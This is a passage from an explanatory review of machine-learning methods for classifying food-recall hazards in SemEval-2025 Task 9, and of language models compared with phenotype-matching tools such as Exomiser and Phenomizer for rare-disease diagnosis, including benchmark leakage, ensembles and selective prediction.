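SRCB, a team from the electronics company Ricoh, won the fine-grained task. *SRCB at SemEval-2025 Task 9* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small model listed likely labels and a language model with 14 billion parameters then chose one.

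The runner-up on both tasks, Phan and Chiang's *MyMy at SemEval-2025 Task 9*, retrieved related articles from PubMed, a database of medical literature, and used them to enrich and balance the training data. Retrieval systems usually give the documents to the model along with the question instead.

PATeam, from the insurer Ping An, combined five fine-tuned copies of Microsoft's Phi-4. The team also had a language model summarise each notice and appended the summary to the text (Wan, Su and colleagues, 2025, *PATeam at SemEval-2025 Task 9*). The HU team used much smaller models, such as DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and trained them with synthetic notices from language models (Saad, Abbas and colleagues, 2025).

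| System | Coarse score | Coarse rank | Fine-grained score | Fine-grained rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastasia | 0.8223 | 1 | 0.1281 | 21 |
| MyMy | 0.8112 | 2 | 0.5278 | 2 |
| SRCB | 0.8039 | 3 | 0.5473 | 1 |
| PATeam | 0.8017 | 4 | 0.5266 | 3 |
| HU | 0.7882 | 5 | 0.5099 | 4 |

Anastasia designed its system only for the coarse task, and the system scored below the word-count baseline on the fine-grained one. All these models use a network design called the transformer, but no type of transformer won consistently: the best encoder models (such as BERT, which turn a text into scores), decoder models (such as Llama, which write text) and combinations of the two scored about the same on each task. HU's result suggests that model size mattered less than one might expect.

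### Narrowing the labels before asking a language model

SRCB's two-step design follows CICLe, or "conformal in-context learning", which Randl and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper. A prompt with two examples of each of 261 hazards would not have fitted into GPT-3.5's context window, so CICLe uses a cheap classifier to shorten the list:

1. Train logistic regression on most of the labelled notices and set some aside for calibration.
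2. For each notice set aside, record the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Choose a threshold that, say, 95% of these probabilities reach.
3. For a new notice, keep every class whose probability reaches the threshold.
4. If one class remains, give that answer. Otherwise show the language model the two most similar training notices from each remaining class and let it choose.

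Suppose the threshold is 0.04, and the classifier gives a notice 0.90 for "chemical", 0.06 for "migration" and less than 0.04 for every other class. The list then contains only "chemical" and "migration", and the language model chooses between them. Conformal prediction guarantees that the list contains the true class at least 95% of the time, provided the new notices resemble those set aside.

That guarantee is an average over all notices, so it is weak for rare classes. If a hazard accounts for 1% of notices, the lists could omit it every time and still meet the 95% target. Setting a separate threshold for each class would fix this in principle, but a 95% guarantee then requires at least 19 calibration notices per class. A class with fewer must go on every list to keep the guarantee. Half of the hazards in the competition have fewer than ten training notices. Randl and colleagues also had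 to lower the target to 80% for hazards and 60% for products to keep the lists short.

CICLe still did better than its own classifier on all four labels. With the rarest classes again left out, macro F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.42 on hazards and from 0.54 to 0.58 on products. On product categories it rose from 0.52 to 0.69, though GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 when given examples of all 22 categories. For hazard categories, the classifier labeled 40% of the notices without calling the language model. A simpler method, giving GPT-3.5 the ten most similar training notices, did better than CICLe on hazards, scoring 0.44.

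Zhang and colleagues tested the value of a shortlist more directly. Their small model's shortlist included the true hazard 98.8% of the time and the true product 97.5% of the time. Compared with a prompt that contained every label, the shortlist raised macro F1 on the validation notices from 65.0% to 67.6% for hazards and from 38.1% to 39.6% for products, and cut training time from nine hours to four. A fine-tuned model given no list reached 68.5% and 38.1%, so the shortlist mainly saved computing time. An extra module that compared each notice with internal representations of all the labels brought the results to 69.6% and 40.4%.

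CICLe may be most useful when classes are unbalanced. In *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning*, Pantelidis, Randl and Henriksson (2025) tested it with two Llama 3.1 models on four other datasets. On the three balanced datasets, it did about as well as giving the model similar examples of every class. On the unbalanced one, Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, it was clearly the best method with the larger model. This is weak evidence that imbalance made the difference, because only one dataset was unbalanced and it also differed from the others in other ways.

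### Synthetic examples for rare classes

Eight of the ranked teams added artificial notices, and these teams tended to score higher. Zhang and colleagues did this for every label with fewer than 50 examples. They asked a language model to write a new notice with the content of an existing one and the style of another, chosen at random.

Much cruder edits also worked. Papadopoulou and colleagues had BERT insert extra words into notices from rare classes, so that a beer "may be judged unsafe primarily due to his possible presence of glass particles". Despite the odd grammar, training on such notices raised BERT's fine-grained score from 0.382 to 0.491, which would have placed fifth in the competition. The model got 277 notices with rarer hazards right, up from 261, but its correct answers on common hazards fell from 656 to 632. It made eight more errors overall, although its macro F1 on hazards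 rose by nine points.

Since the inserted words carry no information about food, the benefit may come largely from repetition. *Ustnlp16 at SemEval-2025 Task 9* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on product classification, using its own split of the data. Plain BERT had a macro F1 of 0.03. Repeating examples of rare products unchanged raised it to 0.25, and editing them at random raised it to 0.30. Adding focal loss to the edited examples brought no further gain. Repeating examples until every product was as common as the most frequent one gave only 0.13, so moderate repetition worked better.

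Some of this gain probably comes from longer training. Plain BERT got only 22% of products right in that test, a sign that it had barely begun to learn the task, and added examples mean more training steps. In Papadopoulou and colleagues' experiments, the edits increased the training set for products from 5,082 notices to 56,082. ModernBERT, which started out much better, fell from 0.485 to between 0.434 and 0.441 with the same edits. RoBERTa's macro F1 on products fell from 0.123 to zero.

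The competition entries therefore do not show whether fluent synthetic notices are worth generating. PATeam gained 15.1 points on the coarse task and 12.0 on the fine-grained one with its summaries, but the team also repeated examples of rare labels, and its comparison does not separate the two effects. Le and colleagues warn that they did not check the quality of their synthetic notices, so some may have the wrong label. Such errors matter most in classes with few real notices to outweigh them.

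### Wrong labels and weak rules

The rarest hazard category is "migration", in which substances pass from packaging into food. It appears in three training notices, and systems labelled it "chemical" in 90% of cases. At the training set's rate, the test set would contain fewer than one such notice on average, so the 90% probably comes from one or two notices and mostly reflects how many systems made the same mistake. Rarity and the overlap between the two categories are both likely causes. The error would matter little to someone deciding whether to eat the food, but it could mislead an inspector looking for the source.

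Several fine-grained labels overlap even more. PATeam's system confused "listeria monocytogenes" with "listeria spp", and "sulphur dioxide and sulphites" with "sulphates/sulphites". More knowledge of food safety would not help a model predict which of two near-synonyms the annotators picked. When two people relabelled 30 titles by hazard category, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.59, where 1 is perfect.

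The ranking has weaknesses. Some participants got around the limit of one final submission by registering several accounts, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they submitted several test runs, which may have given them an unfair advantage. The organisers released the unlabelled test notices at the start, so a team could have labelled them by hand. The organisers later found 42 duplicates in the data, 7 of which appeared in both the training and test sets. These problems could have affected the order of the top four teams on the coarse task, where first and fourth place were only 0.02 apart, but they can't explain the much larger gap in scores between the two tasks.

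These scores are also weak evidence of how well current language models would perform, because the leading teams used Qwen2.5, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. The later study by Pantelidis and colleagues used models from 2024, and its data included no food recalls.

### When an ensemble helps a rare class

The top four systems all combined several models, and the organisers found that ensembles scored higher on average than single models. Whether voting helps a class depends on how often the individual models recognise it.

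Suppose three models each find a share r of a rare class, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote finds a case if all three models do, or exactly two:

r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

Voting raises recall on a class to 0.648 if each model's recall is 0.6, but lowers it to 0.216 if each model's recall is 0.3. Recall stays the same at 0.5, and adding voters enlarges both the gain and the loss. With eleven models, a recall of 0.6 becomes 0.75 and a recall of 0.3 becomes 0.08. Voting can therefore raise overall accuracy while lowering recall on the classes that the individual models usually miss.

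The alternative is to flag a notice when at least one of the three models flags it. This raises recall from r to 1 − (1 − r)³, so 0.6 becomes 0.936 and 0.3 becomes 0.657, but the models' false alarms also add up. The table applies both rules to 10,000 notices, 100 of which belong to the rare class. Each model wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, again independently.

| Rule | Found, if r = 0.6 | Found, if r = 0.3 | False alarms | Precision, if r = 0.6 |
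|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 60 | 30 | 99 | 38% |
| Majority of three | 65 | 22 | 3 | 96% |
| Any of three | 94 | 66 | 294 | 24% |

The main benefit of majority voting here is that it cuts false alarms from 99 to 3. Accepting any alarm makes sense if a missed hazard is much worse than an unnecessary check.

Averaging probabilities, as Anastasia did, penalizes rare classes less than counting votes. If one model gives a rare class 0.90 and the other two give it 0.35, the average is 0.53 and the rare class wins, although two of the three models would have voted against it. With more than two classes, a label can also win a vote without a majority. A rare label with two votes out of five wins if the other three votes go to three different labels, but loses if they all go to the same one, as they probably would for "migration".

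Ensembling brought modest gains. Anastasia's ensemble scored 0.8223, while Anastasia's best single model scored 0.7991 but had no weight in the ensemble. PATeam's voting added 1.1 points on the coarse task and 3.1 on the fine-grained one.

PATeam trained each copy of Phi-4 on a random sample of the notices, drawn with replacement. A sample as large as the original dataset has a 37% chance of missing a product that appears in only one notice. The team first repeated examples of rare labels until each label had at least five, which cuts this chance to less than 1%.

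### Errors that models share

The voting calculation overestimates recall if models fail on the same cases. Suppose the three models always give the same answer in half of all cases and are independent in the other half. With r = 0.6, accepting any alarm then gives a recall of ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.936 = 0.768, so half of the gain over a single model is lost. A majority vote gives 0.624. If the models always agree, both rules give 0.6, the same as a single model.

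The competition offers evidence of such overlap. Randl and colleagues counted how many systems classified each notice correctly, and found a cluster that no system got right, most noticeably for products. If 26 systems each had an independent 30% chance of classifying a notice correctly, all of them would fail on about one notice in 10,600, and the test had only 997. Most teams also fine-tuned similar networks on the same notices, so their models had much in common.

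Language models from different companies can also share gaps in knowledge. In the 2026 tests of Arabic facts by Aijaz and colleagues, described earlier, five open models from several developers mostly lacked the same facts. Those tests measured memory for facts, so the result applies only loosely to classifying recall notices, but models from different companies would probably all know little about a hazard that few web pages mention.

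How to fix a shared error depends on its cause. If all the models lack examples of a product, new labelled notices may help, though a model that can name products outside the training list may not need them. If they all confuse two overlapping labels, the labels need clearer definitions. The organisers suspect that some of the notices no system got right lack the information needed to classify them. In those cases, somebody has to find out what was wrong with the food.

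## Language models against phenotype-matching tools in rare-disease diagnosis

In rare-disease diagnosis, language models compete with phenotype-matching tools, which are a stronger baseline than word counts. Geneticists have had these programs, which compare a patient's findings with curated disease profiles, since 2009. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, report that there are over 10,000 rare diseases and that 3.5 to 8% of people have one. Patients often wait five to seven years for a diagnosis.

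Most rare diseases are probably rare in pretraining data too, but not all are, since doctors may write a great deal about a striking condition that very few people have.

### From findings to a ranked list

The input is a list of findings, such as seizures and short stature, sometimes with the patient's age, sex, and the findings a doctor has ruled out. The output is a list of diseases, most likely first. Recall@1 is the share of patients whose confirmed disease is ranked first.

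Doctors describe the same finding in many ways, so phenotype-matching tools use a standard vocabulary, the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). It arranges about 18,000 terms in a hierarchy, with "absence seizure" under "seizure". A companion database links diseases to the findings reported in patients and cites the publications behind each link. It has profiles for 8,553 diseases in OMIM, a catalogue of inherited diseases. Most of the test cases in this section come from Phenopacket Store, a public collection of patient records that curators extracted from published case reports and coded in HPO terms.

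### How the tools score a match

An unusual finding narrows the possibilities more than a common one, so the tools give it more weight. The usual weight is the finding's information content,

IC(t) = −ln(share of diseases whose profile includes term t).

If 10 of the 8,553 profiles include a term, its information content is ln(855.3) ≈ 6.75. A term in 2,000 profiles gets only 1.45.

Phenomizer, the tool from 2009, matches each of the patient's findings to the closest one in a disease's profile. If the patient has absence seizures and the profile lists another kind of seizure, the match's score is the information content of the most specific term that covers both, here "seizure". The disease's score is the average over the patient's findings. If "seizure" applied to 2,000 profiles, and the patient's only other finding exactly matched a term that applied to 10, the disease's score would be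 (1.45 + 6.75) ÷ 2 = 4.10. Phenomizer then estimates how often a random set of findings would score at least as high against the same disease, because a disease with a long profile matches almost anyone fairly well. It ranks diseases by that probability, lowest first, and uses the raw score to break ties.

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes two later tools. LIRICAL uses likelihood ratios. If 60% of patients with a disease have a finding and 2% of other patients do, the finding multiplies the odds of that disease by 30. Exomiser combines the patient's HPO terms with data from model organisms and gene networks. It normally also searches the patient's genome for rare variants that are likely to be harmful, but it can run on the HPO terms alone, and researchers use this mode to compare it with language models.

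A language model receives the same list of findings as text and outputs disease names. Without retrieval, it can't look up disease profiles and relies on what it retained from training.

### Exomiser against seven language models

Reese and colleagues took 5,213 cases from Phenopacket Store. The cases covered 378 diseases, came from 726 publications, and had an average of 16 findings each. A program turned each record into a short clinical description for the language models, and Exomiser received the same record without any genetic data.

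Free-text answers are hard to score. In an earlier study of 80 published hospital cases, two human graders agreed on only 66% of the scores. Reese and colleagues therefore used software to map each answer to an identifier in Mondo, a disease ontology, first by exact name or synonym and then by the closest match above a threshold. The software found an identifier for 94% of the answers. An answer also counted as correct if it named the group to which the patient's disease belongs, such as "geleophysic dysplasia" for geleophysic dysplasia 2. Findings alone are often not enough to distinguish such subtypes. The same rule applied to Exomiser.

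| System | Right disease first | In the top 3 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, findings only | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| MedFound-176B | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.25% |

OpenAI's o1-preview did best of the seven language models. The three models trained for medicine did worse than the four general ones, which also included o1-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Exomiser's lead over o1-preview grows from 11.9 points when only the first-ranked diagnosis counts to 21.7 points when any of the top ten counts, so choosing Exomiser over o1-preview would help a doctor who reads all ten entries more than one who reads only the first.

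Failures to match disease names to identifiers can't account for the lead. Even if 6% of o1-preview's first answers had matched no identifier and all of them had been right, the model would still have scored below 30%.

There are other reasons for caution. The research team includes developers of Exomiser, although they published all the prompts and responses. The language models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are several generations old. On the other hand, the comparison withholds genome data, the information Exomiser uses best. In the preprint of the study, Reese and colleagues (2025) cite a test on 4,877 patients from the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project in which Exomiser, given both findings and genome data, ranked the right gene first in 82.6% of cases.

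### Why published accuracy varies so widely

Other studies report much higher accuracy for language models. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases, and found an average Recall@1 of 43.3%. That average is a poor guide to any particular system, because 99.6% of the variation between the results reflects real differences rather than chance.

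Scores depended most on the benchmark. Six results on RareBench, a collection of several patient datasets, averaged 52.0%, while two on Phenopacket Store averaged 21.7%. Nguyen and colleagues looked up the diseases' prevalence in Orphanet, a reference database on rare diseases. Diseases affecting fewer than one person in a million made up 52.8% of those in Phenopacket Store and 29.3% of those in RareBench. In a set of 66 diseases from a Chinese list of rare diseases, only 1.7% were that rare, and the best unaided language model scored 64.5%.

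This would be expected if accuracy falls with prevalence, but the evidence is weak. Nguyen and colleagues made the comparison only after their planned comparisons failed to explain the variation, and they could match only 49% of the Phenopacket Store diseases to Orphanet. Some of the RareBench results also come from systems with retrieval or other aids. The gap is smaller for unaided models, whose best scores were 32 to 46% on RareBench and 20 to 24% on Phenopacket Store.

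Another benchmark, MAC Medline, does not fit the pattern well. About 30% of its diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, almost the same share as in RareBench, but models scored only 16 to 20% on it. MAC Medline has 301 diseases with one published case each, whereas parts of RareBench have many patients per disease. RAMEDIS, for example, has 624 patients with 74 metabolic diseases, so a model can score well by knowing a few diseases with many patients. Even DeepRare's scores, with more than 40 tools and knowledge sources available to its language model, ranged from 29% to 73% across seven datasets.

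MINT, a fine-tuned system, also performed much worse on diseases missing from its labelled training data. It ranked the right disease first in 47.6% of outside cases when the disease had appeared in its training set, and in 7.0% when it had not.

Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results at high risk of bias. For 18 of them, the model's training data might have included the test cases. No study followed new patients whose diagnosis was still unknown.

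### Accuracy by prevalence

A better test sorts the cases of a single benchmark by prevalence. Jiang, Fu and colleagues did this in *One Score, Two Decisions*, the source of several examples in the first section. They drew 2,000 cases from a later release of Phenopacket Store and sorted them by Orphanet's prevalence classes. Their ultra-rare group includes diseases with up to nine patients per million people, making it broader than Nguyen and colleagues' group. The less rare group covers diseases affecting at least one person in 100,000. The table gives Recall@1 for some of the systems, counting every patient equally.

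| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Profile matching (the researchers' own program) | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser, findings only (right gene) | 21.2% | 13.3% |

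Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, on the less rare diseases, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right more than three times as often on the ultra-rare ones. A hospital that compared the two only on the less rare diseases would have seen no reason to pay for the larger model.

The decline continues within the ultra-rare group. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 45.8% on diseases affecting 1 to 9 people in 100,000, 18.2% on those affecting 1 to 9 in a million, and 0.4%, or about 3 of 703 patients, on anything rarer. The profile-matching program fell from 34.0% to 26.7% and then 25.2% across the same classes.

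DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 22.4% slightly overstates the benefit of reasoning because it covers only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare patients. With reasoning on, the model reached its output limit on some of the hardest cases and didn't return a usable list for the other 90 patients. Reasoning added 1.9 points on the 849, but the model's score is about 20% if the missing answers count as wrong.

The software that linked disease names to identifiers could also have created part of the gap. Jiang, Fu and colleagues tested it on synonyms it had not seen, and it found the right entry less often for ultra-rare diseases (39.6%) than for less rare ones (49.9%). If it had matched only 39.6% of the best small model's correct answers, that model's true score would be 4.6 ÷ 0.396 ≈ 11.6%. Even with this generous correction, the model scores less than half the profile-matching program's 25.6%.

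The choice of average matters more. Neurofibromatosis type 1 makes up about a third of the less rare cases. When every disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy on the less rare group drops from about 40% to about 10%, while their accuracy on the ultra-rare group stays between 1.3% and 4.9%. Much of the apparent gap between the groups therefore comes from the models' good knowledge of a few well-known diseases. With the same weighting, the profile-matching program is more accurate on ultra-rare diseases (23.3%) than on less rare ones (12.7%).

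### Few patients or few publications?

A language model learns from documents rather than from patients. If it does badly on ultra-rare diseases, the obvious explanation is that its training data contains little about them, not that few people have them, though the two tend to go together.

As a stand-in for the number of relevant documents in the pretraining data, Jiang, Fu and colleagues used the number of patients with each disease in Phenopacket Store, which depends on how much researchers have published about the disease. They couldn't count the documents directly, which Kandpal and colleagues had done for trivia questions. When they compared less rare and ultra-rare diseases with the same number of patients in Phenopacket Store, the accuracy gap, averaged by disease, was 15.1 points. It was 15.9 points without this control, so about 95% of the gap remained. Pairing each less rare disease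 with an ultra-rare one that had a similar number of patients gave a gap of 16.9 points.

This is weak evidence that prevalence matters for some reason other than the amount of text, because the paired comparison had only 13 pairs and the number of cases in a curated collection is a poor measure of how often a disease appears on the web. Neurofibromatosis, for example, has patient charities, news stories and encyclopedia articles that a case count doesn't include. Jiang, Fu and colleagues accept that the control can't rule out exposure as the explanation.

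In RareArena, a benchmark made from openly available case reports, accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer. RareArena attributes the differences in accuracy it did find to how often PubMed mentions a disease. Every disease in the benchmark has at least one open article about it, so even its rarest diseases are less obscure than ultra-rare diseases in general. Experiments on factual recall, in which removing documents lowered accuracy, also suggest that the number of publications is a more likely cause than prevalence. But nobody has yet separated the effects of the two for diseases.

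### A ceiling on selective prediction

A model that is usually wrong could still be useful if its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is high and passes the other cases to a person. Jiang, Fu and colleagues use a simple counting argument to show how much this approach can achieve.

Suppose a model's first answer is right for a share p of N patients, and a confidence rule picks a share c of the patients to answer. The model then answers cN cases. It has only pN right answers in total, so even a perfect rule can't select more than that. The accuracy on the answered cases is therefore at most pN ÷ cN = p/c. It also can't exceed 100%, which gives

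accuracy on answered cases ≤ min(1, p/c).

Llama-3.1-8B has a Recall@1 (p) of 4.6% on ultra-rare diseases, so it gets 46 of 1,000 patients right. If it answers only the 100 cases in which it is most confident (c = 10%), and all 46 are among them, its accuracy is 46%. Better-calibrated confidence can't raise that figure, because the other 54 answers would still be wrong. More generally, a target accuracy of τ requires p ≥ τc, so 50% accuracy on a tenth of the cases requires a Recall@1 of at least 5%. All eight small models fall short. If success means having the right disease among the first five, Recall@5 replaces p, and the limit rules out only four of the eight.

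The models' actual confidence scores do worse than a perfect rule would. Qwen2.5-14B's most confident group contained 16% of the ultra-rare cases, and the model was right in 18% of that group, while a perfect rule would have reached 26%. Llama-3.1-8B was so uniformly confident that its most confident group contained 92% of the cases, and it was right in about 5% of those.

The limit no longer applies to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose p is well above 10%. With reasoning, and with ties in confidence broken in its favour, it correctly diagnosed nearly 79% of its most confident tenth of ultra-rare cases. The profile-matching program did about as well on its own most confident tenth, with confidence measured as the gap between the scores of its first and second candidates. By the same measure, Exomiser was right in 29.0% of its most confident tenth of ultra-rare cases, compared with 13.3% overall. Exomiser's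 top score alone was no use for selecting that tenth, because 228 cases tied for the highest value.

A rule of this kind also affects patients with few recorded findings more than others, and patients at a first appointment often have few. The profile-matching program marked none of its diagnoses as confident for the 217 sampled patients with only one or two findings, although it was right for 19.4% of them, compared with 24.0% of patients with eight to eleven findings.

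### When test cases and disease profiles share a source

In all these comparisons, the tools' scores may be inflated because the test cases and the disease profiles can come from the same papers. For example, if a paper describes three children with a new syndrome, one curator may turn the children into test cases while another uses the paper to write the syndrome's profile. A tool that compares one of the children with that profile is then partly comparing the child with their own record.

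*Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is in Phenopacket Store. Largely the same team conducted the study by prevalence. In 74.6% of cases, the profile of the correct disease cited the paper that the patient came from. On average, a third of the profile had no other source, and in 19.6% of cases the whole profile came from that paper.

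To correct for the overlap, they deleted each link between a disease and a finding if the test patient's paper was its only source, then reran the same tools. The table gives Recall@1 on 2,227 test cases. "Raw similarity" ranks diseases by Phenomizer's average score, without the comparison with random findings.

| System | Original profiles | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomizer | 0.4481 | 0.1217 |
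| LIRICAL | 0.4868 | 0.1724 |
| Raw similarity | 0.6484 | 0.2591 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which uses no profiles, scored 0.1657 on the same cases, and eight smaller open models averaged 0.107. With the original profiles, Phenomizer was right nearly three times as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After the correction it was right less often, and LIRICAL's lead was under one point. (A model that combined DeepSeek-V4-Flash's list with Phenomizer's scored 0.2176.)

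Jiang, Peng and colleagues tested whether deleting entries from a profile lowers accuracy regardless of where the entries came from. On 597 cases, deleting the entries from the patient's own paper lowered Phenomizer's accuracy from 0.4238 to 0.1943. Deleting the same number of equally specific entries from other sources hardly changed it, leaving it at 0.4305.

The correction is nevertheless too harsh in one respect. It emptied the profile of the correct disease in 510 of the 2,227 cases, so Phenomizer could not get them right. But when a hospital sees the next child with the syndrome, the paper will be available and its findings will be in the hospital's software. The original profile is legitimate evidence for that child. It gave an unfair advantage in the test only because the paper described the same patient. Accuracy on new patients probably lies between the two columns. The empty profiles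 don't explain the whole drop, because Phenomizer also fell from 0.3722 to 0.1578 in the 1,717 cases where some of the profile remained.

The raw similarity score still beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by more than nine points after the correction. Some of this lead may come from the choice of diseases. A raw score favours diseases with long profiles, and even with the overlap removed, the typical correct disease had 34 entries in its profile, compared with 12 for the typical candidate. Phenomizer's comparison with random findings removes the advantage of long profiles, but may also remove some real evidence.

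The profile-matching program in the study by prevalence had a similar problem. It scored 25.6% on ultra-rare diseases with the correction and 49.4% without it. The 5.2% in the first section comes from a stricter correction, which deletes every entry that the patient's paper supports, even if other papers support it too, and so removes a lot of sound knowledge. The milder correction behind the 25.6% may delete too little, because a single curator's account created 98.7% of the patient records and contributed about 21,800 entries to the profiles. Jiang, Fu and colleagues therefore tested the program on 243 ultra-rare patients from three collections that other groups had assembled in Germany and Canada. It scored 23.0% overall, but 0%, 19.8% and 53.8% on the separate collections.

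### What the overlap means for Exomiser

Jiang, Peng and colleagues did not test Exomiser, because its findings-only mode natively ranks genes rather than diseases and its usual mode needs genetic data. But Reese and colleagues took their cases from an earlier release of the same collection, and Exomiser compares patients against the same kind of HPO profile, so Exomiser's 35.5% result is probably too high.

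Exomiser's score is too high by an unknown amount. It would fall level with o1-preview if it lost a third of its correct first answers. Phenomizer lost 73% of its correct first answers and LIRICAL lost 65%. Exomiser might well lose less, since its data on model organisms and gene networks don't come from the patients' case reports. Reese and colleagues also accepted any subtype within the right group of diseases, so the intact profile of a related subtype could sometimes have supplied a correct answer. The overlap casts doubt on Exomiser's 11.9-point lead but doesn't show that o1-preview was ahead.

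It has less bearing on how geneticists normally use Exomiser, which is with the patient's genome. The tool can then discard most candidate genes because the patient has no suspicious variant in them, so an inflated match on findings matters less. The 82.6% result with genome data comes from patients in a national sequencing project rather than from Phenopacket Store.

In another recent benchmark, *GraphRareBench* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two phenotype-matching tools outscored a language model, but the result doesn't settle which approach is better. The benchmark uses mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point for ranking the right disease first, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. On 237 test cases, the tools LIRICAL and Exomiser scored 0.502 and 0.322, and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.247. Guo and colleagues made the cases from disease profiles, not real patients,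 by picking two to four findings and replacing nearly all of them with the next broader term. This favours tools that look up the same profiles. With the original, more specific findings, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.313.

### Leakage into the language models

Language models may have had the same kind of help, because the test cases come from published papers and models train on large amounts of medical literature. Neither Jiang, Peng and colleagues nor Jiang, Fu and colleagues checked the models' training data for those papers. Their corrected comparisons therefore compare a tool that lacks the patient's paper with a model that may have been trained on it.

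Earlier exposure to a published case probably helps a language model less directly than it helps a phenotype-matching tool. The tool's profile holds the patient's findings in the same terms as the test, while a model would have to connect a list of coded findings with an article in ordinary prose from its training data. The small models can't have gained much on ultra-rare diseases, as they got more than 95% of those cases wrong. But larger models generally retain more of their training data, and it is the larger models that now rival the tools.

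Jiang, Fu and colleagues also compared the systems on 2,441 patients with ultra-rare diseases whose own papers supplied none of the matching entries in the disease profile. The profile-matching program scored 9.7% on them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning scored 19.3%. These patients' diseases had much shorter profiles, averaging 40 entries instead of 84, so they are harder for any matching program. The patients' papers may also still have been in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data.

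On RAMEDIS, the set of metabolic patients from outside Phenopacket Store, seven of the eight smaller open models beat Phenomizer's 15.5%, and the best, MedGemma-27B, reached 46.0%. This is further evidence that the tools' lead depends on the test set, but RAMEDIS is also public and doesn't record which papers its patients appeared in.

The most informative test would use cases that appeared after a model's training ended and that curators have not yet added to any profile. The tools seem likely to outperform small language models on ultra-rare diseases, because the independent collections support this. Until someone runs such a test, it remains an open question whether they also outperform the largest models.

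### Incomplete findings

Curators code the findings in Phenopacket Store after the diagnosis, when doctors know what to look for. A patient who is still waiting for a diagnosis usually has a less complete record. Jiang, Fu and colleagues imitated these less complete records by deleting the most informative findings from each case, then reran both kinds of system.

| System, on ultra-rare diseases | All findings | 30% deleted | 50% deleted |
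|---|---|---|---|
| Profile matching | 25.6% | 16.6% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 18.6% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

The language model lost more than two thirds of its correct answers at the first deletion step, although it might have been expected to cope better because it could fill gaps with general medical knowledge. The deletion is deliberately more severe than the gaps in real records, which lack ordinary findings as well as telling ones.

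### Newer models

More recent models score higher, but on different tests. In *RareLens* (2026), GPT-5 ranked the right rare disease first in 57.1% of 8,567 cases when it had information from the first visit, and in 81.0% when it also had follow-up results. The diseases and the model stayed the same, so the 24-point gain came entirely from better information about the patient. Better information may also explain much of the difference between these scores and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 22.4%.

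In *KlinikeBench* (2026), which tests some of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%. The benchmark also checks whether a model asks the necessary questions and uses the required tools, and Claude Opus 5.5 met every requirement in only 28.8% of cases. These averages don't show how well the models did on rare diseases.

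## Retrieval, combined systems and physician trials in rare-disease diagnosis

When a language model has little information about a disease, developers can help by adding software that looks the disease up, training the model on cases of it, or adding a phenotype-matching tool that supplies a second list of candidates. In the review by Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, systems with some such help ranked the right disease first in 52.5% of cases on average, compared with 35.4% for language models alone. The two groups were mostly tested on different cases, but four papers tested a system with and without help on the same benchmark, and scores were between 4.5 and 36 points higher with help.

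### How DeepRare searches for a diagnosis

DeepRare, which a team in Shanghai built, is the best-known system of this kind. A language model, by default DeepSeek-V3, directs its many tools. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, which *Nature* published in 2026, describe these steps:

1. Convert the doctor's notes into HPO terms, unless the input is already a list of findings.
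2. Search the web for medical documents that match the findings, search a database of solved cases for similar patients, and run phenotype-matching programs.
3. Draft a list of candidate diseases.
4. If the patient's genetic data is available, rank the suspicious variants and revise the list.
5. Look up each candidate and check it against the patient. If no candidate survives, go back and search again.

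DeepRare produces a ranked list of diseases with links to the supporting sources. Its average Recall@1 was 57.2%, compared with 33.4% for the next best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. The table shows how DeepRare's results varied by dataset when it received only findings. The figures for RAMEDIS and LIRICAL come from Nguyen, Yang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Origin of the cases | Cases | Recall@1 |
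|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Research papers | 40 | 78% |
| MyGene2 | Uploads by scientists and patients | 146 | 74% |
| RAMEDIS | Uploads by scientists, metabolic diseases | 624 | 73% |
| Xinhua Hospital | Hospital in Shanghai | 975 | 58% |
| LIRICAL | Research papers | 370 | 56% |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare | Hospital in Boston | 1,875 | 29% |

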